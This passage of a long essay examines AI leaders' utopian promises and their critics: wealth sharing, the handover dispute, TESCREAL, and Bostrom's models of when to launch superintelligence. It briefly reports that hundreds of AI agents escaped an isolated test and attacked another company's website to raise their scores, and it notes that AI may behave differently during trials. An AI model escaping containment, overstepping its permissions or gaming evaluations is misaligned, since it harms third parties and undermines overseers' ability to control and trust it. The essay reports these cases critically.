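The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *It's Still Easier to Imagine the End of the World Than the End of Capitalism* (January 2025). He found it odd to expect AI to transform everything except the rules of property, and thought the poorest people in such a world might be rich by our standards. Simple arithmetic supports him. If output per person is *g* times today's, and a share *s* of it is divided equally, each person receives *s* × *g* times today's average income. If output per person grows a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it is enough to give everyone on Earth today's average income.

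So sharing would be cheap, but Laine asked why the owners would agree to it. Oil is a rough comparison. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies struck oil there in 1969, and it saved much of the money in a fund for the whole nation. Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship when its oil began to flow in the 1990s, and the ruling family became very rich while most of the population stayed poor. If AI is like oil in this respect, the rules for sharing the wealth need to be in place before the wealth arrives. Marx, who wanted workers to take over the machines, recognized that somebody would have to force the owners to give way.

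Altman has proposed a way to do it. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he suggested that the United States should tax large companies and privately owned land at 2.5 per cent of their value each year, and pay the proceeds to every adult. He assumed that within a decade the companies would be worth $100 trillion and the land $60 trillion, less 15 per cent because of the tax itself. That would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. (Altman said about $13,500.)

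This plan is serious and, unlike most promises of abundance, includes a sum that readers can check. But it would pay only Americans. Amodei noted that income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He was less sure that AI would close this gap than that it would cure diseases, and he said it would be a terrible moral failure if the gains stayed in rich countries.

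The leaders disagree on the remedy even at home. Andreessen's manifesto rejects a universal basic income because it would turn people into "zoo animals". Amodei expects one to be only a small part of the answer. He and Anthropic's other founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which is generous but still lets them choose who receives the money. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he raised a stranger possibility, an economy in which AI systems would give people resources based on what the systems think makes sense to reward, a judgment ultimately derived from human values.

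### The November 2026 dispute over a handover

That suggestion resurfaced two years later. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills relied on unnamed sources and on Amodei's remarks. In February he had said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". She also cited an old company slide that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

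Supporters of handing decisions over to AI often start with an example like the self-driving car. If the car is safer than a human driver, they argue, more people will die if we insist on human drivers. They then apply the same reasoning to medicine, disaster planning and perhaps the economy.

Anthropic's rivals had been objecting for weeks, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said that asking people to give up all control over the future in return for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch". Musk repeated his prediction that people would become "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence, though he has also backed devices that link human brains to computers so that people can keep up.

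Amodei answered the same day in a long post, which appears in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, nobody should give up self-determination for efficiency, and he thought this applied "word for word" to government by AI.

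He then distinguished governing people from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought automating such tasks would save many lives, but he also said that people may need to limit how far AI builds its own successors, and to slow some uses of AI while workers adjust. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

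The evidence that Amodei favours government by AI is thin. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi, who is often critical of AI companies, found that Amodei's denial matched everything he had said in public, and traced the slide to a 2023 presentation that Amodei did not give. Amodei's distinction is also reasonable, since a patient can let a machine read her X-rays without giving up her vote.

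But people could lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over. Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, explained how in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views, not the company's. He imagined a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest money better than any human. Human managers only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong reason to remove them, and its competitors have the same reason to remove theirs. Each company has automated only tasks, yet people no longer run the economy. In a lecture at Harvard, Ball said that many in the industry accept this future because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

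Teslo (2026) gives an example in *Handing over humanity*. An employee of a large AI laboratory told her that he did not prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI, but that he could see no other outcome and that it was at least better than everyone dying. He sounded to her as if he were stating a fact of nature.

Laws can sometimes overcome competitive pressure, however. Mill owners who employed children once had an advantage over those who did not, until governments banned the practice for all of them. A law requiring human approval of certain decisions could work the same way, but only if it also bound companies abroad. Thezvi doubts that any company has a workable plan of this kind, and thinks the only real alternative to a handover is not to build superintelligence. According to *We Did Warn You*, by the satirical blogger therandomarchivist, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed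 on 30 November that developers agree to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Amodei published proposals for regulating AI development the same day. An agreed limit would answer Ball's worry better than any statement about human agency, provided someone could check that companies kept to it.

### TESCREAL and the charge of a secular religion

Many critics think the leaders' predictions make more sense as products of a belief system. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that seven overlapping movements lie behind the race to build AGI. The initials stand for transhumanism, extropianism (an optimistic form of transhumanism from the 1990s), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Rationalists, in this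 sense, are the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking.

Gebru and Torres traced the bundle to eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argued that the movements kept the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence, and that this helps explain why their members see greater intelligence as the route to utopia.

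They also had an engineering objection, which has nothing to do with eugenics. People who make bridges or drugs can test them against a stated purpose. They argued that nobody can properly test an AGI, because nobody can list everything it should do, and they would rather see companies build systems for defined tasks. Employers can assess people for open-ended jobs by trying them out, but an AI may behave differently during a trial. *Is This the Singularity?* describes hundreds of AI agents that escaped from a supposedly isolated test in 2026 and attacked another company's website to get better scores, which is good evidence for the objection.

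Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, made a broader attack in *More Everything Forever* (2025), arguing that Silicon Valley believes in salvation through technology and that much of what it hopes for is physically unrealistic. Mars, for instance, has poisonous soil and hardly any protection from radiation. Becker's chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* takes its title from the same poem as Amodei's essay. It opens with Ray Kurzweil's plan to bring back his dead father. Kurzweil has kept fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, and expects an AI to combine these with DNA from the grave and his own memories. Fedorov had a similar wish, but the boxes hold only what Kurzweil's father wrote down or kept, so the result would at best resemble him.

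Other critics focus more on power. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. People who believe both claims have little reason to want regulation or a public vote on the technology.

AI leaders' predictions have parallels in religion, including the end of an age, eternal life and an all-powerful mind. Amodei warned in his essay against treating technological goals in religious terms. But such parallels are weak evidence that a prediction is false. Advocates of vaccination promised to save children from early death, which many people had prayed for, and vaccination did so. A better test is whether believers say what evidence would change their minds, and change them when it appears. Yudkowsky passes this test because he changed his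 mind about superintelligence, while someone who keeps moving the date of the singularity and never doubts that it is coming would fail.

### Counting claims in executives' texts

Pérez-Urbina tried to measure the ideology. He identified nineteen people with direct power over AI: eleven chief executives, three chief technology officers and five partners in venture capital firms. He then narrowed a pool of thirty-two texts to fourteen, all published since 2017, with two by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject. Musk is not among the seven, because he had published nothing long enough.

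He then coded the texts sentence by sentence. Some codes record excessive trust in technology, which he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, and others record doubts about it or solutions that don't rely on it. He counted the codes per thousand words and gave the most important ones double weight. Each text then has two scores:

adherence = *P* − *A*, and balance = min(*P*, *A*) / (*P* + *A*),

where *P* is the weighted count for the doctrine and *A* the weighted count against it. In his example, a text of 2,000 words has six sentences that treat technology as the engine of progress, with double weight, and four that overvalue efficiency. That makes 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points for the doctrine. With two more for the way the text answers concerns, *P* is 10. If *A* is 5, adherence is 5 and balance is one third, where one half would mean perfect balance.

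In ten of the fourteen texts, the author both promised a nearly ideal future and presented technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. In thirteen, the author admitted some risk and then managed it, justified it or proposed a technical solution. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, in which he admitted no risk. Five of the seven authors scored higher for adherence in their later text than in their earlier one.

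He also found considerable differences among the executives. Andreessen's texts were among the most one-sided, while Amodei strongly opposed the doctrine in a 2023 speech. Pérez-Urbina classed *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign techno-optimism" because it pairs its hopes with doubts and non-technical remedies. He added that even this milder optimism might help companies fend off stricter criticism.

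The scores depend on some questionable choices. An author earns a point for the doctrine by merely acknowledging someone else's criticism, or by refuting a criticism, even correctly. People who write about a risk can also be expected to say what they would do about it. Above all, the method measures how executives write, so an accurate forecast of a cure for cancer would score as badly as a foolish one. Pérez-Urbina himself says the scores are only a guide to closer reading.

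### Motives, forecasts and consent

The most common reply to Gebru and Torres is that a belief's origins don't show that it is false. Chemistry, for example, grew out of alchemy, but its account of oxygen is correct. Origins do matter when people have inherited a value without examining it, such as the assumption that clever people's lives are worth more. But whether AI will speed up biology depends on cells, laboratories and algorithms, and Huxley's presidency of the British Eugenics Society doesn't affect any of these.

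Another reply is that the label groups opponents together. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that it ignores the political differences between these movements, including their left-wing members. Andreessen counts talk of existential risk among his enemies, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. Gebru and Torres answer that both sides think AGI will decide humanity's fate. That is largely true, but this belief leads some people to build AGI and others to demand a ban on it. It cannot by itself explain why companies build AGI, and money and rivalry explain more.

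Executives' financial interests are also a reason to be cautious about their predictions. A drug company profits if doctors believe in its drug, so we ask for an independent trial rather than conclude that the drug doesn't work. An executive's shares are likewise a good reason to discount a forecast that rests on the executive's word, but not to doubt a proof that a computer has checked. The same applies to executives' warnings. Hundreds of agents did attack that website, even if, as some critics believe, talk of extinction is advertising for a powerful product.

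Some objections would stand even if the leaders were sincere and their forecasts correct. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) complains that companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that if AI is as important as Amodei believes, a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build it. Amodei told CBS that he would accept some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, and that he feared a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could.

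His fear is reasonable. Voters often do not get to approve an invention in advance, but the makers of the telephone did not say that it might kill everyone, as some AI leaders have said of AI. Anthropic once helped bring together about 1,000 Americans to revise the principles that guide Claude. They could suggest how Claude should behave, but nobody asked them whether the company should build its successors.

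## Whether a world without problems would be worth wanting

If AI ended most disease, did nearly all the work and left everyone with a generous share of what it produced, people would still have to decide how to spend their days and what kind of society to aim for. Writers had doubts about both long before anyone expected superintelligence.

### Orwell, Arendt and Omelas

George Orwell wrote in *Can Socialists Be Happy?*, a newspaper essay of December 1943, that every attempt to describe permanent happiness had failed. He thought hardly anyone would want to live in the clean, sensible utopias of H. G. Wells. He argued that readers believe in the joy of the poor Cratchit family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* only because their Christmas dinner is a break from hunger. He compared utopians to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache, and concluded that socialists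 should aim for human brotherhood rather than happiness.

In "Can Socialists Be Happy?", Orwell compares most creators of utopias to a man with a toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having a toothache. Orwell may be right that happiness depends on contrast, but the man would still be better off if the toothache were treated. The essay is a good argument against promising endless bliss, but not against removing particular evils.

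The German-born philosopher Hannah Arendt was more worried about idleness. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she distinguished labour, work and action. Labour, such as cooking and cleaning, keeps people alive and has to be repeated every day. Work produces lasting things, such as tables and poems. Action is what people do and say together as equals, above all in politics. Modern society, she argued, had come to see almost every activity as a way of making a living. She therefore thought automation would create a society of "laborers without labor", who no longer knew the higher activities that would make their freedom worth having. She expected them to spend their free time consuming things, not hunting and writing criticism as Marx had imagined.

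Arendt's fear concerns habits, which can change. Athenian citizens found plenty to do in politics. They had the time partly because slaves laboured for them, and machines could give everyone that time without slaves. But AI could also undermine political action, because citizens may feel that their debates are only for show if a machine writes better laws than any assembly.

In her story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), Ursula K. Le Guin explored how much suffering a perfect city could justify. Her narrator describes a joyful summer festival, suspects that readers don't believe in it, and adds a detail to make it credible. Everyone's happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy cellar. The citizens learn this when they are young, and most come to accept it, but a few leave the city for good.

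Someone who judges the city only by its total happiness has to accept the bargain. If 50,000 citizens each gain 1 unit of happiness and the child loses 1,000, the total rises by 49,000. Most readers still think the bargain is wrong, because the citizens are using the child and could never justify this to them. Those who leave the city refuse to benefit from the child's suffering, but they don't free the child.

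By this standard, the present world is worse than Omelas. Nearly five million children under five die each year, mostly from preventable or treatable causes. A technological utopia could do better, since vaccines and robots don't need a victim. But it would fail Le Guin's test if the machines suffered, and billions of digital minds might do so without the citizens knowing it.

### Bostrom's solved world

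In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asked what people would do once technology could solve every practical problem. In a post-work society, machines do all the paid jobs, but people still have reasons to make an effort. They can train for a marathon, learn French or look after their grandchildren. In what he calls a post-instrumental society, people no longer need effort for anything. A pill keeps them fit, a device puts French straight into their brains, and a robot looks after the grandchildren more patiently than they could. Keynes feared that people would struggle to fill their leisure, but he had considered only the milder case of a post-work society.

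Boredom need not be a problem, because the same technology could switch it off. Bostrom was more interested in whether such a life would be good. The five sources of value he suggested might survive include pleasure, which is the simplest and which he thought critics dismiss too easily. Experience can also have what he called texture, as when someone enjoys a beautiful view or a true idea instead of just feeling good. People can also do things for their own sake, such as dancing, or set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they use clubs to get the ball into the hole instead of carrying it there.

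Finally, traditions and other people's wishes can give someone a task that nobody else can do. If a widow wants her husband's oldest friend to speak at the funeral, a machine that gives a better speech is no substitute.

Tasks that people want a particular person to do, such as a eulogy by an old friend, are the best answer to the worry that machines will make people redundant, because they leave people with some real purposes. But these tasks exist only while people care who does them. If widows came to prefer a machine's eulogy, old friends would have less to offer. Pleasure doesn't depend on what anyone else wants, but if it were enough, Mustapha Mond's society in Huxley's *Brave New World* would be a utopia.

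### Fun theory and a life of games

Yudkowsky had approached the same problem as a designer in a series of posts on "fun theory" in 2008 and 2009. He advised people to imagine an ordinary day in their utopia rather than the moment they first hear about it. He thought people need new kinds of challenge, since solving ten thousand similar puzzles is hardly better than solving ten. He also thought they need to shape their own lives, and would lose something important if they became minor characters in a world run by superior minds. He therefore suggested that a superintelligence could improve the background rules and let people manage their own lives within them.

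Bostrom asked what is left for people when machines can do everything, while Yudkowsky wanted machines to hold back so that something is left. Yudkowsky's idea is appealing but hard to accept when someone could be badly hurt. If a climber falls and an AI could save him, it would be wrong to let him die to keep climbing meaningful. But if the AI always saves climbers, climbing is no longer dangerous and loses whatever meaning the danger gave it. A reasonable compromise would protect people from death and lasting injury but let them fail in smaller ways, such as losing a match or writing a bad novel.

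Danaher, who defended a modest techno-optimism, welcomed the end of paid work in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) because he thought jobs were becoming less secure and more closely monitored. He worried more about automation outside work, since people who let software choose their news and their partners might become passive. People could merge with machines to keep up with them, but he thought this might prolong the competition that makes work unpleasant. He preferred a "virtual utopia", in which people live mainly for games, broadly defined to include crafts and sports, and choose among many communities, as in Nozick's framework. He drew on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

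Many people will feel that winning games is a poor substitute for curing a disease. Danaher can reply that the skill, courage and friendship are real even when the goal is trivial. Chess supports his reply, since computers play far better than people yet have shown no sign of taking over the world championship, as the physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023). But a chess player can also be a nurse or a parent, whose efforts matter to someone else's health or happiness, and in a post-instrumental society nursing and parenting might become games too.

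### What people do when they stop working

The bleakest evidence comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed by early 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers had plenty of free time but borrowed only about half as many library books as before, and that the men walked more slowly. The villagers had also lost most of their income, so free time alone may not explain these changes.

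Retirement with a pension usually goes better, though not for everyone. Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov found in 2018 that retirement made older Americans more satisfied with their lives and, after a few years, healthier. The same year, Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among American men rise by about 2 per cent at sixty-two, when they can first claim a state pension and many stop work.

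People who receive money without conditions rarely give up work. In an American trial that reported in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. Eva Vivalt and her colleagues found that the recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group who received $50 a month, and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their mental health improved in the first year, but the gain then faded. In Finland, 2,000 unemployed people who received €560 a month for two years were more satisfied with their lives than other unemployed people, and worked slightly more. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found that Swedes who won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with life over a decade later.

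Losing a job seems to hurt people mainly when they also lose income, status and routine, and a rich society could prevent much of that harm. But the people who lost jobs still lived among others who worked, and could find someone who needed their help. Nobody has tested a society in which no one's effort is needed, which Bostrom calls post-instrumental. The evidence therefore supports optimism about his post-work society but is little help in judging a post-instrumental one.

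### Whether we need to be able to picture it

Carlsmith thinks our failure to describe an appealing utopia is very weak evidence that none is possible. He distinguishes concrete utopias, which are usually tidied-up versions of present life, from sublime ones, which are supposed to be so good that we can't understand them. He thinks the concrete ones are too small, and illustrates this with a joke from Bostrom in which great apes debate whether to evolve into humans and list plenty of bananas as an advantage. The apes would have been right about the bananas, but they could not have imagined music or mathematics.

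The failure is only weak evidence that a far better form of life is impossible. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that such a life is possible, and that people with our brains would fail to describe one attractively 95 per cent of the time if it is and 99 per cent of the time if it isn't. Learning that they have failed should lower your estimate only to about 49 per cent.

But the failure is not evidence for a wonderful future either. Carlsmith's evidence is people's best moments, such as falling in love, when they discover that life can be much better than they had realised. Human brains are small and slow compared with what physics allows, so he doubts that these moments are close to the limit. He admits that he could be wrong if human values turn out to be too limited for anything much better to matter to us. Even if sublime utopias are possible, they are a poor basis for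 politics, because a leader who says that the goal is too good for us to understand is asking people to trust a claim that nobody can check.

The journalist Kelsey Piper has a more practical complaint. In *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?* (2026), she wrote that futurists describe a world a hundred or even a thousand times richer, in which most people have little to look forward to. She thought we should be able to use such powerful technology to build a world people are eager to live in. The commentator Richard Hanania replied that the essay annoyed him because she had imagined AI bringing extraordinary prosperity and still thought the result might be rather bad.

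Hanania's irritation is understandable, because someone whose daughter has leukaemia has a great deal to look forward to in a world with better medicine, even if the futurists describing it are dull. But Piper is right that healthy people can't learn from a list of cures what their own lives would be like, and they will have to vote on the technology too. The Foresight Institute has tried to make such futures easier to picture with two detailed scenarios, one based on powerful AI tools with limited agency. It doesn't recommend either as the single best outcome.

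### Why eutopia may be a narrow target

Even people who want the same things might miss out on most of the value they could have achieved. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines a eutopia as a future with at least 90 per cent of the value of the best one humanity could realistically achieve, and a "mostly great" future as one with at least half the value of that best future. A future has exactly half if getting it for certain would be as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction.

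"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people are free to live almost as they like, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. The paper argues that even this society might lose most of the value it could have had, through a mistake its citizens never notice. It points out that people in most past societies accepted slavery or the subjection of women without seeing anything wrong.

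People might mistakenly own digital minds as property when those minds deserve rights, or give them votes and soon be outnumbered. A society might also fill the world with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no friends and know nothing. That could be close to ideal if pleasure is all that matters, but nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge matter too. There may be no safe choice that counts as a success on every reasonable moral view.

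Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be like a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. With five factors, a society that scores 0.9 on each is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A society that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth is worth only 0.1, although its average score is 0.82.

If each score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the scores are independent, the average value is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Only one future in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the best humanity could realistically achieve, a mostly great future must be worth at least 0.24, and only about 1.6 per cent of futures reach that. The table shows how this share changes when we vary one assumption at a time.

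| How the five scores behave | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|
| Independent, anywhere from 0 to 1, multiplied | 1.6% |
| The same, but all five scores rise and fall together | 13% |
| Independent, but anywhere from 0.8 to 1, multiplied | 98% |
| Independent, anywhere from 0 to 1, averaged | 69% |

So the target is narrow only if the scores multiply and often come out low. Some goods probably do multiply, since better food hardly helps a prisoner in constant pain. But many goods can partly make up for one another, and a free and happy society with rather few languages keeps much of its value. Scores may also rise together, because open debate helps people discover several kinds of mistake. Multiplying the scores shows how a single error could be disastrous, but it doesn't show how likely such errors are.

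Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue from scale. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, a civilisation that fills only our galaxy would achieve about one twenty-billionth of the value available, because roughly twenty billion galaxies are within reach. If value has an upper limit, even a small civilisation could come close to it. But they argue that bad things should be counted separately from good ones, in which case a tiny proportion of suffering in a vast civilisation could cancel most of the value. They accept that some views avoid both results, but find those views implausible for other reasons.

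Like Bostrom's sum of possible lives, this argument will not persuade someone who thinks that leaving the galaxy empty wrongs nobody. It also leaves out the view, suggested by Berlin's pluralism, that some futures cannot be ranked. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves find the conclusion counterintuitive, because it implies that people should prefer a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to many futures that seem wonderful.

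People can still be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common. But engineers could see whether a plane flew or crashed. A society has no such test for its moral choices if it can make a terrible mistake without noticing.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

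One response is to aim for a society that can keep looking for a better one. MacAskill calls this "viatopia", and Forethought describes it as an intermediate state from which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he rejects both a narrow ideal and purely piecemeal problem-solving, and wants society to have the resources, wisdom and flexibility to steer itself. Popper would have approved of the flexibility, but would probably have asked who decides whether society is on track.

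That decision could lead a viatopia into lock-in, a state of affairs that is practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a council has the power to block any change that would reduce society's future options. It might rightly stop one company from claiming the whole solar system. But it could also ban a religious community or a new political party as a threat to flexibility, and nobody else would have the authority to overrule it. A viatopia would need a way to replace the council as well as its policies.

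Ord's Long Reflection, the proposed pause before humanity decides its future, has a different weakness. It might fix people's values without anyone using force. If everyone consulted AI advisers that had learned the same opinions, centuries of discussion could end in an agreement that the advisers' developers had unknowingly determined at the start. A commenter on *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* distinguishes delegating decisions from losing control permanently. People who rely on AI advice are only delegating as long as they can still reject it, which requires some of them to stay practised at thinking without it.

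### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, fears that people will become the pets of superintelligent machines. Nielsen quotes his argument that a person giving orders to a superintelligence would be like an eight-year-old who owns an adult slave, who could probably talk the child into signing a release. Like Ball, Buterin expects competition to push people out of decision-making.

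Buterin opposes giving a small group enormous power to prevent this. He proposes "d/acc", where *acc* stands for acceleration and *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. Developers would speed up technologies for defence, such as vaccines and secure software, more than technologies for attack. He cites Switzerland, where mountains made defence easy and helped the country stay free. Nielsen admires the plan but notes that Buterin doesn't say how to make markets favour defence.

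Strong defences can protect tyrants too. A dictator who could stop every missile, virus and cyberattack would have little to fear from abroad, and robot police could protect him at home. Buterin saw part of this danger when he warned that AI could let a very small elite control a whole country. Defence therefore prevents lock-in only if citizens can also defend themselves against their own government.

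ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) reports that Buterin later proposed a "soft pause", a mechanism in computer hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent in an emergency. This would give people more time to respond, but it is hard to reconcile with decentralisation, because whoever controlled the mechanism could cripple any rival. Requiring several independent groups to approve its use would reduce the danger.

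### Nielsen's wise optimism

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) also wants a future with many kinds of people and minds, but says he is not describing a utopia. He thinks foolish optimists deny the risks of technology, while wise optimists study them and work to overcome them. He argues that society should speed up safety along with new capabilities, an approach he calls "coceleration".

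Nielsen argues that markets provide safety well when customers see the harm quickly. Airlines lose business after crashes, so they have a strong reason to prevent them. Markets do much worse when harm is slow or falls on everyone. Manufacturers adopted the refrigerants known as CFCs because the earlier ones sometimes leaked and killed people, and it took scientists decades to learn that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Governments then had to agree on a treaty to replace CFCs. Nielsen expects much of the harm from superintelligence to be of this slow, shared kind.

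He therefore thinks that making AI systems obedient is not enough. In *Which Future?* (2026), he compares it to making matches safe. Cities control fire with building codes, sprinklers and alarms instead, and Americans spend more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Since each new technology brings new dangers, he expects every society, even a society of machines, to have to keep finding ways to control them.

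Michael Nielsen has become less confident that there is time. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) reports that in November he took his popular textbook on neural networks offline because he no longer wanted to help people learn to build such systems. He asked readers to imagine all the technological problems of the twentieth century, from the hydrogen bomb to climate change, arriving in 1901, then equally hard sets arriving in 1902 and 1903. Governments have spent decades dealing with the real problems and are still working on them.

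Nielsen recognises that his own plan could end in lock-in. Fire safety, aviation and nuclear treaties all depend on somebody watching for danger, and those who watch gain power over everyone else. A system that could detect one person designing a deadly virus could also detect one organising a protest. He hopes cryptography can limit what the watchers learn. For example, a company that makes DNA to order could check each order against a list of dangerous sequences while the order stays encrypted, and learn only whether there is a match. Such methods work for narrow tasks, but Nielsen admits nobody yet knows how to build surveillance that keeps a whole society safe without giving somebody the means to rule it.

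## How much risk the promised world would justify

Even if a technological utopia would be worth living in, the attempt to reach it with superintelligence might kill everyone. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued for accepting long delays to reduce that danger, because so many possible lives depend on humanity's survival. More than twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead took a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. He found that, on this view, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth taking.

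### Surgery for a fatal condition

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thought it was more like a heart patient's decision about a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery, but without it the disease will kill him within months. Yudkowsky and Soares had warned that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replied that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone alive now will die within a few decades unless medicine improves enormously.

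His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposed, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a twenty-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in any year. People whose risk stayed that low would live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

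(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The general formula also allows for how good life is. Let *m*₀ be the chance of dying in a year without superintelligence and *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Someone with a constant yearly chance *m* of dying lives 1 / *m* more years on average, so never launching is worth *q*₀ / *m*₀, and launching now is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁ / *m*₁. Launching is better when

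*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

With *m*₀ at 1/40, *m*₁ at 1/1,400 and no change in quality, this gives 97 per cent again. If superintelligence raised people's remaining years from 40 to only 60, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good, the limit would be 67 per cent.

Bostrom has warned against misreading these limits. In replies to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, he wrote that calling a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. The model shows only that launching raises average life expectancy at any risk up to that level, if its assumptions hold. It leaves out how the years are shared out, whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth, and whether waiting would make the launch safer.

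### How long to wait

A heart patient might postpone surgery if surgeons were getting better at it. Bostrom's next model allows for this by letting safety research reduce the risk each year. Suppose that the risk is now *p* and falls by a steady proportion *k* a year. Waiting then affects a person's expected years of life in three ways, all measured per year of delay:

- The person lives through the wait, which adds 1 year.
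- The launch becomes safer, which adds *p* × *k* / *m*₁ years.
- The person may die before the launch and miss what follows, which costs *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) / *m*₁ years.

Waiting pays as long as the two gains are larger than the loss. With a little algebra, this becomes

*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and *k* is 0.1. At first, a year of delay gains about 71 expected years of life and loses about 18, so it is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, the gain from further research shrinks and the expected loss from dying too early grows. They balance when the risk reaches about 19 per cent, after nine and a half years. Bostrom's appendix gives nearly the same result, a risk of 18.6 per cent after 9.4 years. The results differ slightly because he assumes the risk falls by 10 per cent each year, which is slightly faster than a continuous rate of 0.1.

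In this example, waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, but the machine would still have nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone when launched. The model also overstates the danger of waiting. A yearly death rate of 1 in 40 implies that more than a fifth of the people alive today would die during the wait. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The real rate is lower because many people are young and most of them will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.75 per cent, the same formula gives a best wait of about twenty years, when the risk is down to 6 per cent. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the best wait in this example lies between nine and twenty years, probably nearer twenty.

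The speed of safety research matters even more. Suppose the starting risk is 50 per cent. If research cuts the risk by 90 per cent a year, the best wait in the model is less than two years, because the work is soon done. If research cuts it by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, because more people would die during the delay than the research would save. Many people would decide against launching if progress were that slow and look for another way to extend life, but the model doesn't include that option. Nobody can measure the starting risk or the speed of progress well, and reasonable guesses lead to anything from an immediate launch to a wait of several decades.

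### Discounting, diminishing returns and the worst off

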